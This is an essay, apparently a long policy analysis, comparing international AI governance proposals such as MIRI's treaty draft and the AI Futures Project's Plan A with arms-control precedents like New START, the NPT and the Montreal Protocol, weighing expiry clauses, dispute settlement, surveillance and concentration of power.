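New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and Article XIV allowed an extension of up to five more. The two governments agreed to the full five years in 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire. Inspections had already stopped because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty contained no procedure for suspension. Before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, President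 Putin offered to keep to its central limits for another year, but President Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026).

The expiry date protected both countries from a permanent commitment, but it wasn't tied to whether the weapons were still dangerous. It also meant they had to negotiate a new treaty when they were barely speaking. The inspections ended almost six years before the limits did, though each side could still watch the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, so an AI agreement would be nearly worthless once it lost its inspectors.

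Under the nuclear deal concluded in July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges for ten years and on its stock of enriched uranium for fifteen, and inspectors could monitor its uranium mines for twenty-five. Critics said that Iran had only to wait for these terms to expire, but the United States left first, in May 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. Trump withdrew without using the deal's dispute procedure, which had deadlines of a few weeks. He could end American participation on his own because his predecessor had made the deal as a political commitment and never sent it to the Senate as a treaty.

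The negotiators had also protected the deal against Iranian cheating. If any participant complained formally to the UN Security Council, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief for Iran but could not veto the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the next month. By then it was far too late to save the deal. Iran had passed the limit on its uranium stock in 2019 and begun enriching to 60% in 2021, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

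The lapse left the other parties worse off in one respect, because Iran could now make enough material for a bomb faster than before the deal. American officials had thought it needed two or three months, and the deal lengthened that to about a year. By 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that the time had fallen to about twelve days, because Iran had built better centrifuges and learned to run them. Plan A's destructible data centres are meant to avoid this outcome, but Iran's engineers would have kept their knowledge even if every centrifuge had been destroyed.

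### The treaty that became permanent

The American and Soviet sponsors of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, had wanted it to last indefinitely. Italy, West Germany and others were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons forever, so Article X provided for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of members would choose between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods.

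At that conference, in May 1995, Indonesia and several other countries proposed renewing the treaty for 25 years at a time, to keep some leverage over the nuclear powers. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967, and in return Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it sets no date. Regular renewals would have let the other members ask each time what the five had done. The conference instead made the treaty indefinite, without a vote. In exchange, the nuclear powers offered a stronger review process and a statement of principles, which set a 1996 deadline for negotiating a ban on nuclear tests but no date for disarmament. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 failed to agree on a final document.

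So a temporary inequality became permanent when its beneficiaries were most influential. Members have never amended the treaty and could hardly do so now, because an amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear powers.

But permanence also did some good. The MIRI drafters observe that people generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. If the treaty had come up for renewal in 2020, it might not have survived. Anyone designing an AI agreement has to decide whether an unfair treaty that lasts is worse than a fair one that doesn't. If one secret superintelligence project could kill everyone, as the drafters believe, the lasting treaty is better. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller has more reason to worry about MIRI's Executive Council, whose two founding members could prolong their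 special position for as long as they liked.

### How a pause can turn into rules

Biologists once paused some of their experiments, reconsidered the risks and resumed in less than a year. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. One kind might have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would have put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. They also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

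Participants at the February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California, agreed that most of the work could resume if scientists matched their precautions to the estimated danger, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as no evidence of serious harm appeared.

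When Berg and his colleagues announced their pause, they named the event that would end it. They then replaced it with graded rules, so nobody had to choose between a total ban and no limits at all. They had great advantages over anyone trying to pause AI. The people who had to stop were a small group who mostly knew each other, and few of them stood to lose money. Most importantly, a biologist could test a suspect bacterium in a sealed room and survive a mistake. Testing Plan A's expert-level AI in guarded data centres would be similar, but testing superintelligence would not, at least if Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure would be the last.

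Critics complained that scientists at Asilomar had written the rules for their own work. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took the complaint seriously and in July 1976 halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to hear both sides. After several months the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions, which the city wrote into law. Cambridge is a better model than Asilomar for any government that has to decide whether to end a halt in AI, because the panel had nothing to gain from either answer.

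The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has the best procedure for changing course. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. Panels of experts review the evidence at least every four years, and members can then "adjust" the timetable for any chemical the protocol already covers. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. An adjustment binds all members about six months later, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. In 1990 the members changed the target from halving use to phasing it out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

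An AI agreement could easily copy the regular reviews, but the voting would be much harder to copy. Being outvoted did a government little harm under the ozone treaty because chemical companies had found substitutes, but a government outvoted on superintelligence might lose everything. The ozone treaty's members have also used adjustments mainly to tighten their limits, while Plan A's governments would mostly be loosening theirs and would face commercial pressure to do so too fast.

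### Settling disputes

In a critique of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, the writer 1a3orn first complains that the plan explains in detail how the two countries would watch and threaten each other, but not how they would settle a disagreement before one of them destroyed the other's data centres.

The plan's example is a dispute in 2031 over continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job. A Chinese company gets promising results. The technique would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests, because developers test a model before release and this one would keep changing afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the US president, who telephones Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. Under the plan, countries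 would generally ban a practice if most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", thought it unsafe.

1a3orn objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements are supposed to narrow what the parties can fight about. The World Trade Organization's procedures, for example, let a small country win a case against a large one. Without such a procedure, governments would hesitate to sign, and the strongest countries could prevail even though there is little reason to expect them to make the wisest decisions. But 1a3orn doubts that the gap is an oversight, because any tie-breaking rule that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

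One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone designed one. The author added that, in the meantime, open research backed by the threat of destruction would still be a significant improvement on the present, even if governments had to improvise case by case. 1a3orn answered that a leader in Beijing or Washington would be trading a vague danger from AI for the definite danger of letting a rival cripple the economy.

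In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo compared this loose structure in Plan A to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War. Staff from the two countries talked constantly about who would invade where and who would supply what, even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. He pictures hundreds of officials in each government in similar contact every day, rather than two leaders signing a treaty and going home. Each country would regulate its own companies, and there would be no global regulator above them.

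Daily contact would certainly catch many problems before they reached a president. The wartime alliance is also an encouraging example of how quickly rivals can start to cooperate. But the two sides had a common enemy they could both see, and their alliance broke down within about two years of victory.

Arms treaties usually provide something in between. Deep Cuts' *Future formats of nuclear arms control* notes that they often create special bodies for grievances and ambiguous cases, such as New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission. These bodies cannot make a great power obey. Russia postponed a meeting of the commission in November 2022, three months before suspending the treaty. Even the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A commission is mainly useful for resolving honest misunderstandings, because it lets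 specialists establish the facts before a leader takes a public position.

Under MIRI's draft, a member accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Five days is short for diplomats, but on Davidson's figures, an intelligence explosion might take only 15 days if Plan A failed in 2033.

The MIRI draft also has a serious flaw. Its surprise inspections need a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. Each superpower would still run its own intelligence effort and receive all of the technical body's data, so it would know where to look but could not force an inspection of the other's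 sites.

### Who could read what people ask their AI

1a3orn's other main objection is surveillance. To check what chips are doing, Plan A would give governments physical access to readable data-centre traffic. By the late 2030s, on the plan's own assumptions, people would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. A government that could read all this would know nearly everything important about its citizens and opponents.

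Plan A promises some privacy through "zero data retention", which means that an AI provider keeps no record of what its customers ask. According to 1a3orn, the plan would cap the computing power that runs under a full guarantee at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, with another 100 million under a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. It would allow 100 billion with no guarantee, so conversations on about 99.9% of the permitted capacity could be inspected and stored. The plan also sets no penalty for a government that quietly starts keeping records of conversations, although a country that trains a forbidden model risks losing its data centres.

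The author replied that surveillance would be even worse under the alternatives, apart from a complete shutdown. If the race continues, a few companies or one government may control the best AI, with no outsiders watching. Plan A would spread it among many companies in several countries and publish how each system was trained. The author added that the plan would still work fairly well with much more private use and without its ban on releasing the weights of advanced models.

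Other participants argued about how much privacy people have to lose. One pointed out that the American government can already, in theory, read conversations with commercial AI systems, and that few people run models on their own computers. European governments might also insist on AI that their neighbours could not spy on, which private customers could use too. 1a3orn replied that medium-sized companies can run open models on servers they control, and that strong encryption protects even people who don't use it, because its users no longer stand out as suspicious. Another commenter drew a legal distinction that seems important. An American official who wants somebody's conversations now has to give the company a reason, and may have to lie, but would not have to ask the company at all if there were a tap on the cable.

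Another commenter made the most general objection, arguing that any plan that handles the danger from AI without concentrating power has a very similar version that also gives extra power to whoever carries it out, and that the governments in charge will always prefer that version. In the commenter's view, China and the United States could easily agree to everything in Plan A except the privacy, since both would gain and the people who lost would have no part in the negotiations. The commenter concluded that only a full shutdown avoids the problem, unless the public watches very closely and votes accordingly.

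This is a stronger argument than the complaint about missing procedures, because better procedures would not stop two governments that both want to drop a safeguard from amending the treaty. The author answered that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, are far less dangerous than one global dictator. The author is right about this, but has retreated from the hope that the plan would keep power widely spread.

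The MIRI drafters admit that their shutdown measures could also help an authoritarian government. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. This would burden far fewer people than Plan A's monitoring, which could reach everyone who uses AI. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the leading conferences attract about 70,000 people. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company managed to control a superintelligence, between one and ten people might hold that power. They suggest limiting each authority narrowly, requiring several countries to approve its use and making its work transparent.

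### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines how far such monitoring might have to go. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but they have no way to uninvent a technology.

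Nuclear weapons came close to being what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. But they need rare materials and large factories, so only governments can make them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from sand in a microwave oven. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but among billions of people a few do, and deterrence works badly on someone who is willing to die.

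His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually reach a set of capabilities that makes devastation extremely likely, unless they have first left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing illegal things, the world cannot reliably solve its largest coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. The first weakness leaves civilisation exposed to bombs that are easy to make. The second leaves it exposed to weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and to small harms that add up when millions of people cause them. He also describes a technology whose danger nobody sees until it is too late.

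The remedy for bombs that are easy to make is preventive policing, which stops nearly everyone who tries before they succeed. Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Computers interpret the recordings, and an officer reviews anything suspicious. Such a system could also help a tyrant detect every conspiracy and so make a bad regime permanent, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. He does not claim that the hypothesis, if true, settles whether anyone should build the system. He warns that even a system kept switched off amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

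Dangerous AI training, unlike a bomb made from sand, still needs a vast data centre, and as long as it does, governments can watch buildings and leave people alone. If it ever becomes possible on home computers, a treaty that still tried to prevent it would need something like the policing Bostrom describes. People who fear tyranny therefore have a reason to care when a halt ends. They also have an uncomfortable reason to accept MIRI's limits on research, because controlling a few thousand researchers now might avoid having to watch everyone later.

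Bostrom suggests making monitoring less dangerous by requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system can operate, and by showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision. Plan A could apply this to its cable taps. An automatic classifier might flag a request that looked like an attempt to build a weapon, but nobody could read it until a court and a foreign inspector had both agreed. American and Chinese officials have little reason to protect each other's citizens, so one of the required permissions would have to come from a court or a privacy agency with its own legal powers.

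### Which safeguard answers which danger

| Safeguard | Danger it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation unless both governments agree to stop | Early lapse | One government can prolong the limits for its own advantage |
| Expiry unless both renew | Permanence | One government can end the limits by refusing |
| Loss of chips on leaving | Early lapse | Would probably not hold a superpower |
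| Regular adjustment on expert advice | Permanence, and a lapse caused by outdated limits | Both governments would want a veto |
| Standing body for disputes | Lapse through a misunderstanding | Either side can stop attending |
| Several keys to monitoring data | Tyranny | Fails if the key-holders collude |
| Many AI providers and open research | Tyranny | More participants who might cheat |

Negotiators could make the choice between the first two rows less stark by having the limits loosen gradually instead of ending all at once. If the United States and China failed to renew a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, for example, the limit could triple each year, reaching about 2.4 × 10^26 after five years. This would give both governments time to return to the talks and avoid a single date on which a race would begin. But a government that wanted higher limits could get them by refusing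 to renew, so the limits would have to rise slowly enough to make refusal unattractive.

Plan A could also make it easier to freeze the ceiling than to raise it. Either government might have the right to freeze it for three months while independent scientists examined a new method, but raising it would require both governments' agreement and a favourable report. With this right, the American president could have frozen the Chinese work in the 2031 quarrel without threatening anybody. A government could abuse the right to hold back a rival, but the freeze would apply to both countries and so hold back its own companies too.

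Friedman wants any agreement to begin with narrow obligations and concessions that each side can reverse, and to include outside arbitration, withdrawal periods and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. The Iran deal, for example, would have been harder for one president to abandon if Congress had written it into statute.

Domestic law is also the only item on Friedman's list that offers much protection when both governments want the same bad thing. Congress could make the monitoring powers expire every few years unless it voted to keep them. It has done this since 2008 with Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, and it renewed that power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date would therefore force Congress to debate the surveillance, but Congress could keep renewing it. Americans could at least challenge the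 powers in that debate, in court and at elections, while Chinese citizens would have to rely on their government's restraint.

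## Whether this is a middle course or a grand design under another name

A scheme with good expiry clauses and strong courts can still be a grand design if it leaves the world reorganised according to somebody's plan. The AI Futures Project describes its own Plan A in both modest and grand terms. The launch post calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of", while the introduction to the scenario calls it a "positive vision" for avoiding catastrophe and reaching a flourishing future. Avoiding catastrophe is a limited aim, but Popper distrusted aims like reaching a flourishing future.

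### Earlier attempts at a third way

In his Forethought essay *Viatopia*, William MacAskill argues that people cannot muddle through the arrival of superintelligence, but he rejects utopias just as firmly. He points out that some people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and that their descendants found obvious mistakes in it. He would aim instead for a viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future", much as lost hikers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where to go.

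MacAskill adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who called things like health, income and freedom of thought "primary goods" because rational people want them whatever else they want. A society's primary goods might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill would add conditions that help people steer society, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

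MacAskill thinks Popper's piecemeal method cannot set priorities when many huge problems arrive together. Popper's rule of fighting the most urgent evils first is little help to someone deciding whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to avoid extinction, because the remedy for one evil makes the other worse. He seems right that somebody has to look further ahead.

Viatopia is a broader version of the "long reflection", which MacAskill and Toby Ord promoted earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take its time debating what the best kind of society would be before committing to anything. The economist Robin Hanson criticized this idea in 2021. He argued that small local changes often add up within decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse, so preventing all such change for centuries would require what amounts to a world government.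 This objection mostly doesn't apply to MIRI's halt, which would block one technology and let people change nearly everything else.

Viatopia is also more ambitious than the middle course. A realist in Niebuhr's sense would be suspicious of anyone who claimed to know that a society was on track to become a near-best one.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni offered a less ambitious combination in *Mixed-Scanning* in 1967. He thought that surveying every option was impossible, but that Lindblom's small steps could lead in a circle or nowhere. He used weather satellites as an illustration. Photographing the whole sky in detail would produce far more data than anyone could analyse, while watching only the places that had recently had storms would miss a storm somewhere new. Etzioni would use one camera to scan the whole sky roughly and another to examine whatever looked suspicious. He thought governments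 should similarly make a few fundamental decisions after a broad look at the alternatives, then many small ones within the limits those decisions set.

This describes the middle course rather well. Refusing to build superintelligence for now would be the fundamental decision, and yearly adjustments to a ceiling or list of approved methods would be the small ones. In *The Active Society* (1968), Etzioni also advised decision-makers to take cheaper, more reversible steps before costlier, less reversible ones.

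But one of Etzioni's examples should worry supporters of a temporary halt, because it shows how an emergency can set a level of spending that outlasts it. By his figures, American defence spending rose from 5% of national output in 1950 to 10.3% in 1951 because of the Korean War. After the war, Congress went back to adjusting the budget in small steps, but at the new level, between 9% and 11.3%. Etzioni used this to show that small decisions depend on earlier large ones.

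Niebuhr's record supports bold action more than his reputation for caution suggests. He left the Socialist Party in 1940 because it opposed helping the countries fighting Hitler, and the next year he helped found a magazine, *Christianity and Crisis*, to argue American Protestants out of neutrality. He thought Nazi tyranny was worse than a war against it, and that people who waited for a morally pure way to resist would not resist at all. But he didn't believe victory would make the world just. So a person can favour enormous force for a limited end without becoming a utopian.

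Hitler had already invaded several countries, however, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Niebuhr was much more doubtful about using force against dangers that were only predicted. In *The Irony of American History* (1952) he warned Americans against the temptation to treat a future conflict with the Soviet Union as certain and start a preventive war. His example therefore supports an agreed halt better than it supports the MIRI draft's last resort, a military strike on a country that might be about to build a superintelligence.

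### Whose options stay open

All these third ways depend on keeping options open without deciding which is best. Critics can reply that nobody can do this neutrally, and a small theorem from economics helps their case.

In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer, without judging how good the options are. They proposed three rules that look harmless:

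- All sets with only one option offer equal freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that obeys all three rules is by number of options. The first rule ranks the sets {a} and {c} equally. Adding b to both means {a, b} ranks equally with {c, b}. The same step shows that {c, b} ranks equally with {c, d}, so any two pairs rank equally. The argument extends to larger sets, and under the second rule a larger set ranks above a smaller one.

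Counting options gives absurd results. Suppose one policy would let people build superintelligence in 2040, 2041 or 2042, and another would let them build it in 2040 or never. The first policy offers three options and the second offers two, but most people would say that the second leaves them a more important choice. They would be judging that the difference between 2040 and never matters more than the difference between 2040 and 2041. Amartya Sen similarly argued that three dreadful options give a person less freedom than three excellent ones. Any sensible measure of open options therefore includes some view of what is worth choosing.

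A long halt preserves the option of never building superintelligence, but someone who is dying now loses the chance of a cure developed by it. Plan A would leave more room for cures, but ordinary careers would be hard to find by the mid-2030s. People with different values will disagree about which loss matters more.

People with very different ideals can still agree to prevent extinction, which closes every option that anybody could want, and permanent dictatorship, which closes nearly all of them for everyone but the dictator. Popper expected this kind of agreement about obvious evils. People agree less about items further down MacAskill's list. Many Amish communities, for example, would not count rapid technological progress as a good for society. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a related complaint about Rawls in 1973, arguing that primary goods such as wealth help people pursue individual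 plans of life more than they help people whose ideals depend on a shared way of life.

So a halt needs some view of the good, but only a very thin one. A programme for abundance needs much more.

MacAskill's list also contains an apparent contradiction, because he wants to keep many futures possible but wants the structures that do so to be hard to overturn. Constitutions have long handled this problem. The West German constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, because its drafters remembered how the previous republic had ended. The clause makes a few things permanent so that voters can keep changing the rest. Locking in a means of correction can therefore be reasonable, at least if the people it protects can use it themselves.

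### Krier's objection to the plan

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, calls Plan A an "administrative utopia". The AI Futures Project quotes and answers his nine objections in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. He says real government strategies usually leave plenty of choices open, whereas Plan A is a step-by-step guide worked out from first principles. He thinks it "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for the uncomfortable trial and error that real life requires. He also thinks that people learn about a technology by developing it, and that they would understand AI far less well today if they had stopped at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

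The AI Futures Project replies that "the exact opposite is true". It expects that without a deal, developers would have a few months at most to try alignment methods before they have to rely on their AIs, whereas a deal would give them ten more years to experiment, make mistakes and try different regulations. Companies would choose their own methods, and regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous ones. The project agrees with Krier about GPT-2, which is why it would let AI improve to roughly the highest level that people can control before pausing.

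The two sides are partly talking about different experiments. Plan A would give researchers much more time to experiment on AI systems, but it would leave less room for experiments with institutions. The United States and China would adopt licensed data centres, open research and a shared ceiling at about the same time, so nobody could compare them with a similar country that had done something else. A commenter under the reply makes a milder version of this point, saying that compulsory openness might help officials adjust their policies later but is also a very large change to make at the start.

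The project's defenders have a good answer to part of this. One of the plan's co-authors says in the same discussion that the strictest form of research transparency is not essential and that looser rules would also fit. Another co-author, Ryan Greenblatt, says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan is reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, and that bad versions could develop into better ones. The day after the launch, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the team still had "tons of uncertainty" and invited other people to write competing scenarios, which a Utopian engineer of Popper's kind would not usually do.

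Krier also objects that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research is permissible and limit the world's computing power and robots. The project answers that it proposes no central planner, that more companies and countries would share power than do now, and that it would use tradable permits where it could. It first listed this objection among Krier's misrepresentations of the plan. Two days later it removed the item from the list, though it still considered his description misleading. Removing it was fair, since American and Chinese regulators would decide which methods were too dangerous to use.

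One of the authors concedes that Plan A would give governments a larger role in AI than they have today, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to handle it badly. In another reply, in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a team member complains that people assume AI safety advocates want to concentrate power for the greater good, but admits that the stereotype "has some basis in reality".

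Scott Alexander thinks the fear of state power is exaggerated, at least for chips. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he guesses that rules like Plan A's would make the AI chip industry more annoying to work in, moving it from about the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile. Otherwise, he expects little effect on the balance between freedom and oppression. That seems plausible for the factories, but Krier also worries about rules for research, robots and people's incomes.

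Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will become. Krier says that muddling through is still the best approach except for a narrow set of risks, such as biosecurity, that justify precautions. He denies that superintelligence is one of them. He does not expect a sudden, uncontrollable leap, or think that very capable AI has to be a single entity with its own drives. If he is right, small steps will keep working and Plan A is far too large, but if the AI Futures Project is right, small steps will stop being enough.

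One of the plan's authors suggests that nearly all the disagreement comes down to whether superintelligence is real. A participant in the discussion replies that he firmly believes it is, and that this is part of why he objects to the plan. Someone who expects AI to become immensely powerful has more reason to worry about which governments will oversee it.

### What Plan A would build

In its first years, Plan A mostly stops people from doing things. Its later stages, which would build a new economy and eventually a new kind of government, are the hardest to reconcile with the modest aim.

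The growth that expert-level AI makes possible would create a new arms race. In an example from *Introducing Plan A*, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. To prevent this, governments would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that every party could monitor. They would also cap growth at one doubling a year by trading permits for computing power, according to Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

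In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Everyone else lives on a citizens' dividend, which starts at $25,000 a person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, in dollars adjusted for falling prices.

Kokotajlo himself warns that when people lose their jobs they also lose political power, because governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". The dividend would make them rich but wouldn't restore that power. It would also give voters an overwhelming reason to keep the arrangement. According to Krier, the money would come from the permits the state sells, so a candidate who wanted to abolish the permits would have to explain what people would live on.

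Alexander also describes AI forecasters and advisers that would help voters and politicians see where their policies were leading. The authors hope that trustworthy AIs could convince people that the recommended policies would go well. This seems awkward for a plan based on correction. Better forecasts would make mistakes easier to catch, but if the AIs are wrong in a way nobody has noticed, they may also persuade the people who would otherwise have objected. The authors would tax AI persuasion heavily, though they say they don't love that solution.

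Alexander stresses that handing the final safeguards to AI, around 2040, need not lead straight to superintelligence. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he thinks people should wait until then. After that, he expects superintelligences to solve any solvable philosophical problems and help human governments plan the best possible future in space. The team left that part out of the main text because it feared that discussing what kind of auction should be used to allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

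Alexander is presumably joking a little. All the same, people who ask only for time do not normally need a policy on galaxies.

Defenders can say that most of this is a forecast of what would follow from the deal. The plan's introduction calls the implementation a recommendation and the effects predictions. But that distinction is hard to follow, because permits and dividends are policies that governments would have to choose. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the scenario while the team was writing it, also complained that readers could not tell which parts to aim for and which were there for realism. He would prefer a slower handover to AI, and according to Zvi Mowshowitz, so would the team.

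Another defence is that governments could adopt the early part of the plan and refuse the rest. They could at first, but the later handover is meant to remove the risk that the deal collapses. If that risk stayed at a little over 6% a year after 2040, a deal still in force then would have only about a 2% chance of lasting until 2100. A government that rejected the handover would need another way to make the deal last, or would have to finish the work on alignment very quickly.

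A commenter in the discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* calls a handover to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and would rather use the present political momentum to get a full shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the AI companies know people do not want AI to take charge but have no better idea. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligence at all. If he is right, every plan that ends in superintelligence contains a handover. Plan A is unusual mainly because its authors wrote theirs down, which makes them more honest than most of their rivals but no more modest in their aim.

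### The pivotal act

Before he campaigned for a treaty, Yudkowsky argued that the first group to build a sufficiently powerful and obedient AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act". He meant a single intervention large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that would kill everybody. His usual example is an AI that disables the most advanced computer chips everywhere, although he has said this only stands in for whatever the group would really do.

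The stated aim of a pivotal act is as narrow as MIRI's. The group would prevent one evil and then, in the hopeful version, let humanity take its time. Yet the pivotal act is the clearest case of decisive design in the debate, because a few people would decide, without asking everyone else, which technologies the world may have. Nobody could appeal, and the group would still own the machine that enforced the decision. A limited aim is therefore not enough to distinguish a middle course from a grand design.

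The researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that merely planning such an act does harm. If other companies and governments learn that a laboratory intends to impose its will on the world, they have good reason to fear it, race it or attack it. He preferred regulation that outsiders can see and take part in.

A treaty answers much of that objection, since its members negotiate the terms in public and agree to be bound. But the MIRI draft would apply its prohibition to non-members and allow sabotage or military strikes to enforce it, so to a country that never signed, the halt might resemble a pivotal act by two governments.

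### Four tests

If aims are a poor guide, the mechanics of an arrangement should be a better one. Four questions, which come from none of the proposals themselves, seem to catch most of what critics mean by a grand design:

- Does the arrangement shrink unless people renew it?
- Could people with other values undo it?
- Does it only forbid things, or does it also prescribe what people must do?
- Can those who run it keep the power it gives them?

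The race belongs in the comparison too, because it is what people get if they choose nothing.

| Proposal | Shrinks unless renewed | Others could undo it | Only forbids | Operators could keep their power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | No | Only if Washington and Beijing agree | Almost | Yes, the two founding governments |
| Plan S | Unclear | Yes, perhaps too easily | Yes | Unclear |
| Plan A before the handover | Its ceiling rises, but the institutions grow | At a fast-rising cost | No | Partly; many companies and countries share it |
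| Plan A after the handover | No | Only if the AIs allow it | No | Yes, by design |
| US options of Lifland and colleagues | No, though meant as stopgaps | Yes, by ordinary politics | Mostly | With difficulty |
| Steps proposed by Amodei | Voluntary parts can lapse | Yes, by ordinary politics | Mostly | The companies keep most of theirs |
| Buterin's compute cut | The cut ends, but the locks remain | Yes | Yes | Yes, each signing body keeps a veto |
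| Pivotal act | No | No | Depends on the group | Yes |
| Unrestrained race | No | Not once somebody has won | Neither | Yes, the winner |

The race does badly on everything except how much it prescribes, since it makes no rules. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, doing nothing could soon leave a few people in control of the only superintelligences in existence, though critics of a halt often write as if it left the future open. Anyone who rejects Plan A because it concentrates power needs another way to keep a few people from gaining that control.

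Buterin's scheme shows why a restriction should be considered separately from the mechanism that enforces it. After the cut ended, every industrial AI chip would still need weekly signatures from three bodies, and any one of them could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. None could single out a rival, but each would have considerable power to stop everyone for as long as people used those chips.

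MIRI's draft does well where Plan A does badly. It contains no dividend, no economic zones and no programme for a better society, and its inspectors would never command an AI more capable than those that already exist. It is harder for an official to become a dictator with only the power to refuse permission than with command of a billion expert-level AIs. The draft does badly on the first two questions, because its ban continues until two governments agree to end it. A voter in Brazil could do almost nothing to end the ban if she wanted superintelligence to cure her illness, or to make it permanent if she preferred that. Loosening the ban gradually by default would fix some of this, but it would be much harder to give Brazil a real say without losing US or Chinese support.

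Its prohibitions also prescribe more than they appear to. A law against teaching certain methods restricts what universities can do, and approved lists of techniques dictate how companies work. But a researcher who obeyed these rules could still live in any kind of society, under any government, and hold any view of what AI is ultimately for. By contrast, someone who disliked Plan A's economy in 2037 could not move to a different one.

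The tests can conflict. Friedman lists the obstacles an American president would face in carrying out Plan A: companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and states influence the supply of energy. Friedman offers these as reasons the plan might never start, but they are also the main reasons to think Americans could undo it later. A president who could override them all in 2029 would leave his successor with much more power than any previous president has had. China has fewer such obstacles, and Friedman complains that Plan A ignores how AI might further strengthen the party-state.

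Popper's two tests, of aim and scale, give a similar ranking. Every proposal in the table except Plan A's later stages passes on aim, because it can claim to fight a definite evil. But nearly all the proposals fail on scale. The exceptions are the purely American measures, which cover one industry in one country and which Congress could amend after a year.

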